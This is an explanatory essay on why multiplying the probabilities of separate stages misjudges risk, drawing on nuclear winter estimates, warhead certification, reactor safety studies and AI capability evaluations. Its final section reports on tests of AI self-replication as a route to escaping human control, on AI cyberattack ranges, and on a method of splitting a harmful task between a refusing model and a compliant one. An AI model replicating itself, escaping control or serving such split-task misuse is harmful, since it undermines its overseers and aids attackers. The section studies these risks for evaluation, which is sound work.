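The difference between an input's total-order and first-order indices measures how much the input matters through interactions. A second-order index gives the share of variance due only to the interaction between two particular inputs. *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening* (2026) proposes estimating it by comparing cases whose inputs are close together.

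The extreme case is an output that is the product of two independent inputs, each with an average of zero. Suppose each input is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The output is then +1 when the signs match and −1 when they differ. Knowing one input doesn't narrow the output, because the other could still make it +1 or −1. Both first-order indices are therefore 0, and both total indices are 1. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) gives an example with the same indices. A modeller who held one input at its average of zero and varied the other would get an output of zero every time, and might conclude that neither input mattered.

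Masses and fractions can't average zero, so interactions in a real smoke calculation are less extreme. The indices for the invented four-factor example are as follows.

| Input | First-order index, smoke in Tg | Total index, smoke in Tg | Either index, logarithm of smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each factor with a spread of 1.5 | 7% | 21% | 13% |
| Each factor with a spread of 2 | 23% | 53% | 37% |
| All four added up | 60% | 147% | 100% |

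When the estimate is measured in teragrams, interactions account for about 40 percent of its variance. (The total indices add up to more than 100 percent because each interaction counts towards every factor involved.) On a logarithmic scale the interactions disappear, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The amount of interaction therefore depends on whether the researcher measures the possible error in teragrams or as a multiple. Both scales are valid, but anyone who claims that two links interact needs to state which one they are using.

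Estimating Sobol indices also takes many model runs. A common method needs about 12,000 for ten inputs, whereas Cheung's group ran its climate model 24 times. Modellers would have to use a fast statistical substitute fitted to a small number of full runs, and it might smooth over a threshold that none of those runs had crossed.

*Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) points out that the usual division of the variance is unique only when the inputs are independent. If fuel affects both the amount of soot and how high it rises, those two inputs share some of the variance, and the method doesn't determine how to split it. One alternative, the Shapley effect, averages each input's contribution over every possible order in which the inputs could be learned. This gives a definite split, but the analyst still has to supply the correlations. No index can reveal an interaction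 that the model leaves out, such as chlorine chemistry on organic smoke in a model that assumes pure soot.

### Multiplying the probabilities of stages

Some assessments give each link a probability instead of a range, and multiply. The rule for three stages is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

A common mistake is to multiply probabilities without accounting for how they depend on each other. Suppose an analyst thinks each of 20 cities has a 50 percent chance of sustaining a firestorm. If the cities are independent, the chance that all 20 have firestorms is about one in a million. But if the analyst is unsure whether modern concrete cities can sustain firestorms at all, then either nearly all of them will or nearly none will, and the chance that all 20 do is close to 50 percent. The expected number of firestorms is ten in both cases, so an analyst who looked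 only at the average would miss the difference.

People make mistakes with long lists of stages even when they know the rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, and so about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and betting markets put his chance of the nomination at 75 percent, whereas a 50 percent chance at each of the two remaining stages would have implied 25 percent.

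*Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a fuller account of the argument, gives three reasons why multiplying the probabilities of successive stages gives too low a result. People struggle to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages had happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a longer list almost guarantees a smaller product. Ten stages at 80 percent each give 11 percent, but at 95 percent each they would give 60 percent. Yudkowsky concluded that the method was "doomed" and that people shouldn't use it.

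That goes too far. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that people frozen after death will one day be revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had used conditional probabilities throughout, and had said so in a footnote. He accepted that it is hard to imagine that the earlier steps have succeeded. But he argued that listing the steps makes people think about each one, and that businesses get fairly good forecasts this way when they estimate how many website visitors will buy something. Those businesses can check each rate against thousands of past customers, but nobody can do the same for firestorms.

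Refusing to multiply probabilities is no safer. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, discusses people's apparent tendency not to multiply even when events are independent, and suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis might help explain it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how to make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. Ten independent routes to famine, each with a 10 percent chance, would give a 65 percent chance of famine overall. An analyst can therefore lower the apparent risk of nuclear winter by dividing the chain into more stages, or raise it by adding more routes.

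### A probabilistic estimate and its critics

*A non alarmist model of nuclear winter* combines these steps for a war involving the United States or Russia and more than 100 detonations. It estimates that 20 percent of such wars would cool the land by at least 1°C and 1 percent by at least 4°C. (It also gives 4°C as the top of a 90 percent range, which would normally imply a chance of about 5 percent.)

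The post's most important input is the amount of soot that a war with 100 small weapons would put into the stratosphere. It takes 5 Tg, from Toon's group, as the 95th percentile and 0.0044 Tg as the 5th, and fits a lognormal distribution to them. It assumes that 13 to 30 of today's larger weapons would produce as much soot as 100 small ones, and that on average 30 percent of detonations would be over cities, with a range of 0.7 to 80 percent. It then converts soot to cooling with a curve fitted to the results of Xia's group.

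The lower figure for soot looks doubtful. The modeller started from 0.2 Tg in the Los Alamos work and reduced it because only some of the soot emitted would reach the stratosphere. But 0.2 Tg is about the amount that had already risen above 12 kilometres in the Los Alamos fire model, so the reduction seems to make the same correction twice. The lower figure could still be defensible, because the Los Alamos group thought it had overestimated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100.

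A commenter objected to blending the two groups' results. The groups disagree mainly about whether firestorms would form, so the commenter thought the model should estimate that probability and use it to weight the outcomes. Under the lognormal curve, the small war has only about a 9 percent chance of producing more than 2.5 Tg, whereas someone who thought the two groups equally likely to be right would put the chance at about 50 percent. The modeller agreed that the crucial distinction was binary but had found no fair way to weight it. When the modeller raised the lower figure to 0.5 Tg, the estimated cooling increased sharply.

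Another commenter questioned whether a firestorm is enough. The Los Alamos group later ran simulations with more fuel, which it considered firestorms. In these, 5.5 and 6.4 percent of the soot reached the stratosphere within 40 minutes, compared with 6.2 percent in the original. The later simulations used the same dry air that critics had objected to, so they don't settle the question, but they suggest that a simple yes-or-no model based on whether a firestorm forms would also be incomplete.

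The post also cut off the top of the soot distribution because the full distribution included amounts that the modeller considered infeasible. This cut has little effect on the typical simulated war. But cooling of around 6°C contributes most to the post's expected deaths, and fewer than 1 percent of its simulated wars cause that much cooling. Its estimate of 75,000 deaths a year, averaged over years with and without a war, therefore depends heavily on the part of the curve with the least evidence.

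### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful probability assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability of a catastrophe X as

P(X) = P(X, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X, if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the calculated risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument behind that figure is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall risk is about one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility of a mistake. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. A physicist had put the chance that it would create a dangerous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than any believable chance that the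 physics behind the number was wrong.

Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into inadequate theories, inadequate models and mistakes in calculation. They cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some mistakes arise only when two pieces of work are combined. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a contractor's software gave results in imperial units and NASA's software treated them as metric.

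Doubt about an argument could in principle lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is tiny, almost any alternative is higher. For estimates in the middle of the range, the correction is smaller and could go either way. Suppose a model gives a 1 percent chance of severe cooling, but there is a 10 percent chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the chance of severe cooling would be 20 percent. The overall chance is then 2.9 percent, nearly three times the model's estimate. Under the same assumptions about error, a model's estimate of 95 percent would fall to about 88 percent.

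A 10 percent chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate for this subject. The method used in 1985 would have predicted almost no ozone loss from a war with small weapons, and forecasters were badly wrong about how high the Kuwaiti smoke would rise. Ord and colleagues point out that adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is flawed. If two arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent. If they rely on the same climate code and the same assumptions about soot, that chance could still be close to 10 percent.

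## Weapons stockpiles and reactors: the record of certifying systems from their parts

People in two other fields have relied on tests of parts for decades, so there is some record of how often the conclusions drawn from such tests are wrong. The United States has maintained its nuclear weapons without exploding one since 1992. Since the 1970s, analysts have calculated the risk of reactor meltdowns from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other components. The reactor record is more informative because several reactors have melted down.

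### Warheads without explosions

A modern US nuclear weapon has about 6,000 components, according to the National Academies' 2002 review *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*. Engineers can still fully test most of them, but not the nuclear subsystem, which has two main stages. In the primary, chemical explosives compress a plutonium core, or pit, until it explodes. That explosion sets off the secondary, which usually releases most of the energy.

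The weapons laboratories combine three kinds of evidence about these stages. They run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, such as X-raying a collapsing mock-up that contains a substitute for weapons plutonium. They simulate the whole explosion on supercomputers. They also check the simulations against records of more than 1,000 nuclear tests, the last in September 1992. Every year the laboratory directors tell the government whether they think testing needs to resume.

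Since 2001 the laboratories have organised this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. The National Academies' *Overview*, part of a review of the method that Congress requested in 2006, gives the example of a detonator. It needs 100 volts to fire, give or take 5, and the firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin M is the difference between the two voltages, and the uncertainty U is the sum of the two possible errors:

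M/U = (150 − 100) / (10 + 5) ≈ 3.3

Even in the worst case, the detonator receives 140 volts and needs 105. At a ratio of 1, the lowest voltage supplied would just equal the highest voltage needed, so the laboratories look for ratios well above 1. They do the same at other "performance gates", the points in the explosion where a quantity must pass a threshold. For example, the primary must release enough energy to drive the secondary.

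Good ratios at every gate may not be enough, because passing one gate narrowly can change what happens at later gates. The reviewers wanted the analysis to include these connections, but the laboratories did this only partly. According to the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, from the same review, the laboratories usually simulated the primary and secondary separately, so variations in the first calculation didn't reach the second unless a designer added them.

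The simulations also had four adjustable parameters, or "knobs", for processes that scientists did not understand in detail, and the laboratories set these to match past tests. As with tuned climate models, a good match could hide errors that cancelled each other out. Few of the old tests were close to a performance threshold, so the laboratories had the least data on the conditions in which a weapon would begin to fail.

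### The value of a thousand full tests

Full tests of nuclear weapons can reveal failures that tests of their parts miss, but nuclear winter researchers have no record of full tests to consult. The W80 is a warhead for cruise missiles that bombers carry externally, in freezing air, over long distances. Engineers fired samples of its explosive at −65 degrees and tested its entire electrical system in cold chambers. But they did not explode a complete chilled warhead until January 1981, after production had begun. It gave only a fraction of its intended yield, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a private website. The engineers had anticipated the cold, but until then they had tested its effects only on separate parts.

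Opponents of a test ban cited problems with past designs as a reason to keep testing. *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, written in 1987, examined 14 such designs and found that their problems had little relevance to the weapons then in service. The 2002 review concluded that almost all the problems either needed no nuclear test to correct or came from inadequate testing during development. Inadequate testing seems to explain the W80's problem. This is a good argument for keeping tested designs, but it also implies that designers can't safely skip the full test of a new one.

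Predictions made without a full test have sometimes been fairly accurate. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without testing its design, and the National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* notes that designers of the first bombs predicted their yields to within a factor of two. An error that large would be unacceptable for a modern warhead, but it would be a great improvement for nuclear winter, where estimates of the soot that reaches the stratosphere differ more than twentyfold.

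### Ageing and altered designs

The old tests provide little evidence about ageing. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories exploded about one stockpile weapon a year, and all but two were newly made. The 2002 reviewers found that the failures cited in the testing debate had all appeared within three years of a weapon entering service. But a programme that mostly exploded new weapons could hardly have found a fault that takes forty years to develop.

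The laboratories must therefore predict ageing from studies of materials. In 2006 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, concluded that most primaries would last at least 100 years (Liang 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*). After 2010, tests began to show some effects of age on plutonium. In *Plutonium Aging* (2026), JASON found that the changes are gradual and don't call present performance into question. It expects new estimates of the margins by fiscal year 2030. It recommends both focused experiments and integral ones, which test several processes together. It also warns that some statistical analyses are "difficult, and risky", especially when they use old data from tests done for other purposes.

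Alterations raise a different problem, because small changes from successive refurbishments can add up until a warhead is no longer much like the one that designers tested. In the 2000s the government proposed a new warhead, the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW), with larger margins. The reviewers thought the laboratories could in principle certify such a design without a nuclear test if it was "close" enough to tested ones. But the laboratories had no agreed measure of closeness, the same gap that Oberkampf and Trucano found in fluid simulations. Increasing one margin can also reduce another. Adding plutonium to a primary increases its yield but might make it less safe if an accident sets off the surrounding explosive at one point.

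The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) judged that the ability to maintain the stockpile without testing was better than the 2002 reviewers had expected. It was also "gravely concerned" about possible shortcomings in the inspection of ageing weapons, which had not been providing the data designers would need. The laboratories have found and solved problems since 1992, which is evidence that the approach works. But nobody has exploded a warhead to check the final judgement, so the absence of known failures is weaker evidence than it would be for a product in daily use.

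The reviewers thought the laboratories should borrow more from reactor risk assessment, particularly its way of separating two kinds of uncertainty. As with the firestorms in 20 cities, it matters whether failures are independent or share a cause. A second identical warhead is a good backup if the first has a random defect, but no help if the design they share is faulty. Reactor engineers had learned the importance of this distinction from a fire in Alabama.

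### Fault trees, event trees and the Browns Ferry fire

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted a way to estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened, so it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen planned to calculate and add up the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures. Earlier safety analyses had assumed that a minimum amount of emergency equipment would work. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, instead treated every failure as possible and gave it a probability.

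The method uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree.

In a made-up example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Either of two pumps can then cool the core, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, and this sequence damages the core once in 10 million reactor-years.

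On 22 March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to foam in a wall. The fire spread through cables in a room beneath two reactors' shared control room. It disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of the first reactor and most of those of the second, according to Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. Operators used pumps that were not part of those systems to keep the fuel covered with water, and neither core melted.

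The emergency systems were meant to back one another up, but their cables ran through the same room. Tests of the individual pumps would not have revealed this, and a fault tree that listed the pumps and valves but omitted the cable routes would have missed it too.

The *Reactor Safety Study* had made some allowance for shared causes, but after the fire analysts treated them much more systematically. One common method assigns a fraction β of each component's failures to causes that also disable its twin. If each pump fails with probability p, then

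chance that both fail ≈ βp + p²

With p at 1 in 100 and β at 10 percent, both pumps fail about 11 times in 10,000, which is eleven times the estimate that assumes independent failures. A third identical pump would hardly help if the shared cause disabled all three, though it would make total failure a hundred times rarer if there were no shared causes.

Analysts estimate β from failures in working plants, so it can include shared causes nobody anticipated. For fires and floods, they also trace which cables and machines are in the same rooms. Nuclear winter researchers can search for shared causes in a similar way, but they have no record of past failures from which to estimate the causes they miss.

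### Calculated and observed meltdowns

The *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The NRC acknowledges in its history of the study that the executive summary stated very low accident probabilities more confidently than the limited data justified. An outside review in 1978 concluded that the study had understated its uncertainties.

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The emergency pumps could have prevented the meltdown if the operators had left them running. The accident involved an interaction between the stuck valve, a misleading instrument and the operators' training. Perrow built a theory of accidents around such cases.

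The factors that combined in the accident were not new. The *Reactor Safety Study* had already identified small leaks and human error as important. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no core damage.

In 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed disabled its backup generators, as Fire Engineering's *The Fukushima Daiichi Explosion and Fire Probabilistic Safety Analysis* describes. Three reactors melted down. Engineers had known about shared causes of failure since Browns Ferry, but the plant's defences were designed for a much smaller tsunami. Damage also spread between reactors, although most risk assessments covered only one reactor at a time. An explosion at the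 first reactor damaged cables that workers had laid to restore power to the second.

Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts worldwide in 19,000 reactor-years, or one per 1,900 reactor-years. The table shows how many melts other rates would have produced over the same number of reactor-years.

| Rate | Core melts per reactor-year | Core melts in 19,000 reactor-years |
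|---|---|---|
| *Reactor Safety Study* | 1 in 20,000 | 1 |
| Common regulatory target for existing plants | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Observed | 1 in 1,900 | 10 |

Defenders of the calculations reply that this average combines very different reactors. Visualizing Energy notes that most of the core melts occurred in the industry's early years, many at experimental reactors, and that designs and regulation have since improved. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues studied mainly second-generation Western reactors and found major improvements since Three Mile Island and a recent rate of core damage similar to the calculated rates.

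Critics answer that analysts can only assign probabilities to failures they have thought of. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, summarises a statistical study by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette that questioned the accuracy of the calculations. They estimated a 50 percent chance of another accident at least as serious as Three Mile Island within 10 years, and of one at least as serious as Fukushima within 50 years, but stressed that these figures were extremely uncertain. Wheatley and Sornette also worked on the more reassuring analysis, so the two positions are closer than they look. A method can give roughly the right rate for ordinary core damage and still predict the worst accidents poorly.

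The appeal to improvements is reasonable, but people can abuse it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* observes that after an accident, people in other countries often say that they don't build or operate reactors that way. Anyone who excludes every accident on such grounds will never find a record that contradicts the calculations.

A fairer check counts only the melts since the last set of lessons. The world's reactors ran for about 6,300 reactor-years from 2012 to 2025, or about 450 a year, and none melted. At the long-run average of one melt per 1,900 reactor-years, about three would be expected, and the chance of having none would be only about 4 percent, so that average is probably too high for today's plants. But even at one per 5,000, there would be a 28 percent chance of no melts, so fourteen years without one can't confirm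 a rate of one per 20,000.

### Finding interactions before they cause a disaster

Analysts in both fields were best at predicting interactions that involved a quantity already in their calculations. The amount of plutonium appears in the analysis of both yield and safety, so designers could see from their calculations that the two conflicted. It was harder to notice that cables shared a room, or to anticipate what operators would believe about a valve, because a list of equipment and failure rates need not include either.

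Precursor analysis can capture interactions that nobody predicted, because it starts with a real incident in which some safeguards failed. Analysts then use an event tree to calculate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail too. An incident with a 1 in 100 chance of ending in core damage counts as a hundredth of an accident. A 1982 study screened 19,400 incident reports and found 52 significant events between 1969 and 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. The analysis can still miss a later step that the event tree omits.

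Integral test facilities let engineers trigger interactions between a reactor's parts on purpose. At the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho, they built a small working reactor and, starting in 1978, drained its coolant while the fuel was hot. In early tests the fuel stayed cooler than computer codes had predicted, so the codes had erred on the safe side. A small reactor combines the flow of water, the heat of the fuel and the emergency pumps, though it doesn't behave exactly like a full-size one.

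Nuclear winter researchers could come closest to precursor analysis by measuring the smoke from every large urban or industrial fire, including those whose smoke stays low. Relying on the famous wildfire plumes could overstate how often smoke rises high, because those plumes are famous for having done so.

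## AI risk split into separately tested capabilities

People who assess AI risks also divide a feared outcome into steps and test the steps separately. They would not let an AI system attack a real hospital, so they measure the skills that such an attack would need. But they can also build an imitation network and let the system attack it from beginning to end. Unlike nuclear winter researchers, they therefore have results for both separate skills and whole sequences, sometimes from the same system.

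### Replication and cyberattacks, skill by skill

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation set up in 2023, tests AI models, the trained programs behind products such as chatbots. In 2025 AISI introduced RepliBench, a set of tests for the component skills of autonomous replication, in which a model would copy itself onto other computers without human help.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. AISI treats the skills tested as prerequisites for escaping human control. The tasks were simplified, and AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. Models have improved a great deal since then, so today's best ones would probably score above 60 percent.

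An average success rate of 60 percent doesn't show how likely a model is to complete the whole sequence. Suppose replication requires five skills. If a model succeeds at each one 60 percent of the time, independently, it completes the sequence about 8 percent of the time. A model that succeeds 75 percent of the time at four of them and never at the fifth has the same average but can't replicate.

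A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a model is unable to carry out cyberattacks. Component tests suit this common type of argument well, because if every route to the harm needs a certain skill and the model clearly lacks it, the other skills don't matter. Passing every component test is much weaker evidence of danger, because the model might still fail to combine the skills.

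*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) divides a set of representative attacks into stages and uses data and expert interviews to find the bottlenecks, the stages that give attackers the most trouble. In a made-up example, an attack has three stages that take a person 2, 10 and 88 hours. An AI that did the first two instantly would save 12 percent of the time, while one that halved the third would save 44 percent.

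This is a sensible way to choose what to test, but the bottleneck can change. If AI cut the 88-hour stage to 4 hours, the 10-hour stage would become the longest. The stage that is hardest for a person may be easy for a model, or the reverse. The security company Irregular tested one model on attacks against real software and hardware, which experts had sorted by predicted difficulty. The model solved 14 percent of the easy tasks, 15 percent of the medium ones and 17 percent of the hard ones.

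### Finding flaws and using them

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, separately examined the model's ability to find a flaw in software and its ability to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. On about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit writing, the model was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months.

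The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262 percent above the 2025 average, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free use for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

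The later step also improved the earlier one, because a model that can write exploits can check whether a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms overall. Two companies reported that the model combined several minor flaws into a serious attack, so someone who rated each flaw alone would have underestimated the danger.

### Ten steps at 90 percent

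If a task has ten steps and an agent (an AI system that acts on its own over many steps) succeeds at each 90 percent of the time, multiplying gives

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent.

This assumes that the steps are independent and that one failure ends the attempt. An agent that notices every failure and can retry each step once completes each step 99 percent of the time and the whole task about 90 percent of the time. If it notices only half its failures, those rates fall to 94.5 percent and about 57 percent.

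If failures at different steps are not independent, the step scores barely constrain how often the agent completes the whole task. An agent that passes each of ten steps in 90 percent of runs could complete the task 90 percent of the time, if all the failures occur in the same runs, or never, if every run fails at exactly one step.

Success on long tasks also depends heavily on small differences in reliability that component tests can hardly detect. A model that is 99 percent reliable at each step has a 61 percent chance of finishing a task of 50 independent steps, while one that is 99.9 percent reliable has a 95 percent chance. A tester who tried one step ten times would probably see ten successes from either model. Component tests are therefore least informative when a model is nearly perfect at each step, which is when it begins to complete long tasks.

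### When testers measured both

AISI calls its imitation networks cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on this range and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. As recently as August 2025, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reported that current models all scored zero on the company's own ranges unless they received hints.

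AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level tasks that tested single skills, and completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Applying the 73 percent rate to each of the 32 steps and multiplying would have given a chance of about one in 24,000. Many of the steps were surely easier than the expert tasks, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it shows how far off naive multiplication can be.

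If the 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, a 30 percent success rate would require about 96 percent reliability at each step, and failed runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. The model completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failures averaged about 18. The failures were probably concentrated at a few hard steps late in the attack.

The same model at first failed to complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the failure revealed almost nothing about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The Kuwait oil fires had the same limitation as a test of nuclear winter, because the smoke stayed too low to test the later links.

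By May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3. Models were also nearing the maximum score on the single-skill tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks but completed The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts, fewer than one would expect from those component scores alone.

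Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closest to comparing how models perform on single steps with how they perform on whole scenarios. Irregular gave two OpenAI models three kinds of short task and ten long scenarios. The scenarios also required the models to plan and recover from mistakes.

| Average success | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks, short tasks | 94% | 100% |
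| Finding and exploiting flaws, short tasks | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection, short tasks | 51% | 52% |
| The three short-task scores multiplied | 41% | 52% |
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The product is too high for Sol and too low for Astra. It is a crude estimate, since a scenario doesn't consist of one task of each kind, and evasion may matter little in some scenarios. Still, small gains on the short tasks went with a doubling on the long ones, as one would expect from a long chain. With ten equally reliable steps, raising each step's reliability from 88 to 95 percent raises the whole chain's from about 27 percent to 59.

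The difference was even greater on AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the totals as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. More time or different prompting might have helped Sol, but nobody would have predicted such a large gap from short-task scores that differed by 1 to 15 percentage points.

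AISI also saw both Astra models form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which no model had done before on AISI's ranges. Testing every item on a list of known attack techniques would have missed this behavior, because it would not have been on the list.

Whole-task scores can be hard to interpret too. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best models anyone can download trailed the leading closed models by about 4 months on single skills and nearly 7 on the ranges. AISI considered the range result weaker evidence because it had so few ranges. It also couldn't tell from the runs whether a model stalled because one step was too hard or because it lost track of a long plan. Testers could find out by starting the model at the step where it stalled, with everything from the earlier steps in place. If it then succeeded,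 the step itself was not too hard.

### Research work with and without help

Developers also want to know how far AI can automate AI research, since that could speed up the development of every other capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures this inside the company. Working without human help, agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

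Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but 25 percent of those that involved writing complex code to run finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, agents would complete it unaided about a fifth of the time. If a researcher did the coding, the success rate could rise to 79 percent, so agents could help a great deal even if they rarely completed the whole project alone.

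Scores can also include help of this kind without showing it. In OpenAI's figures for January to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Those successes don't show how often the agent would have finished alone.

### Novices and laboratory work

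In biology, the main worry is that AI could help someone with little training do dangerous work. Testers divide this work into knowledge, design, written instructions, troubleshooting and practical work. AISI found that non-experts' odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI as with only the internet. It also found in 2025 that models could gather the pieces of a DNA design but struggled to put them together in the right order.

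*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, reported as a 4.16-fold improvement. The only exception was the long-form task, where novices scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result from a single task fits the worry that AI's help with short questions may not carry over to longer work.

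Written tests leave out practical work, which the randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) was designed to include. Novices worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with help from either AI or only the internet. They attempted five tasks that together represent one longer procedure, so researchers can compare how much AI helps with each task and with the whole procedure.

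Such trials are slow, however. This one tested models from mid-2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. That month, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Performance in biology may not follow the same trend, but anyone who relies on a laboratory trial has to judge how much the models it tested differ from current ones.

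### Models that are safe only on their own

Testing models one at a time can miss what two can do together. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes pairing a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that doesn't. A malicious user can divide a task so that the capable model does the difficult but innocent-looking parts and the weaker model does the easy but harmful ones. In experiments on producing insecure code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative posts, such combinations succeeded much more often than either model alone.

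The first model passes its test because it refuses harmful requests, and the second passes because it isn't capable enough to carry them out. Misuse requires both capability and compliance, but someone can get the capability from the first model and the compliance from the second. Jones and colleagues concluded that even a perfectly aligned model (one that always behaves as its developers intend) could contribute to misuse without ever producing anything harmful.

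The weaker model in such combinations has become much stronger since 2024. AISI found that the best downloadable models now perform like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025. Users can often remove the safeguards of downloadable models. A developer's safety assessment can therefore go out of date when another company releases a complementary model, even if the developer's own model hasn't changed.

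Tests of single models can still be useful despite this finding. If the capable model helps little with the innocent-looking parts, the combination won't be much more dangerous than the weaker model alone. But testers need to measure how much it helps, and they can't do that by counting refusals of openly harmful requests.

### How test conditions change the score

A model's score also depends on how much computing the testers allow. On the ranges, each tenfold increase in computing added a similar number of completed steps, with no sign of a plateau. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) for each range run, but only 2.5 million for each task in its long-term comparison of single skills. Without the 2.5 million limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate how long a task they could handle.

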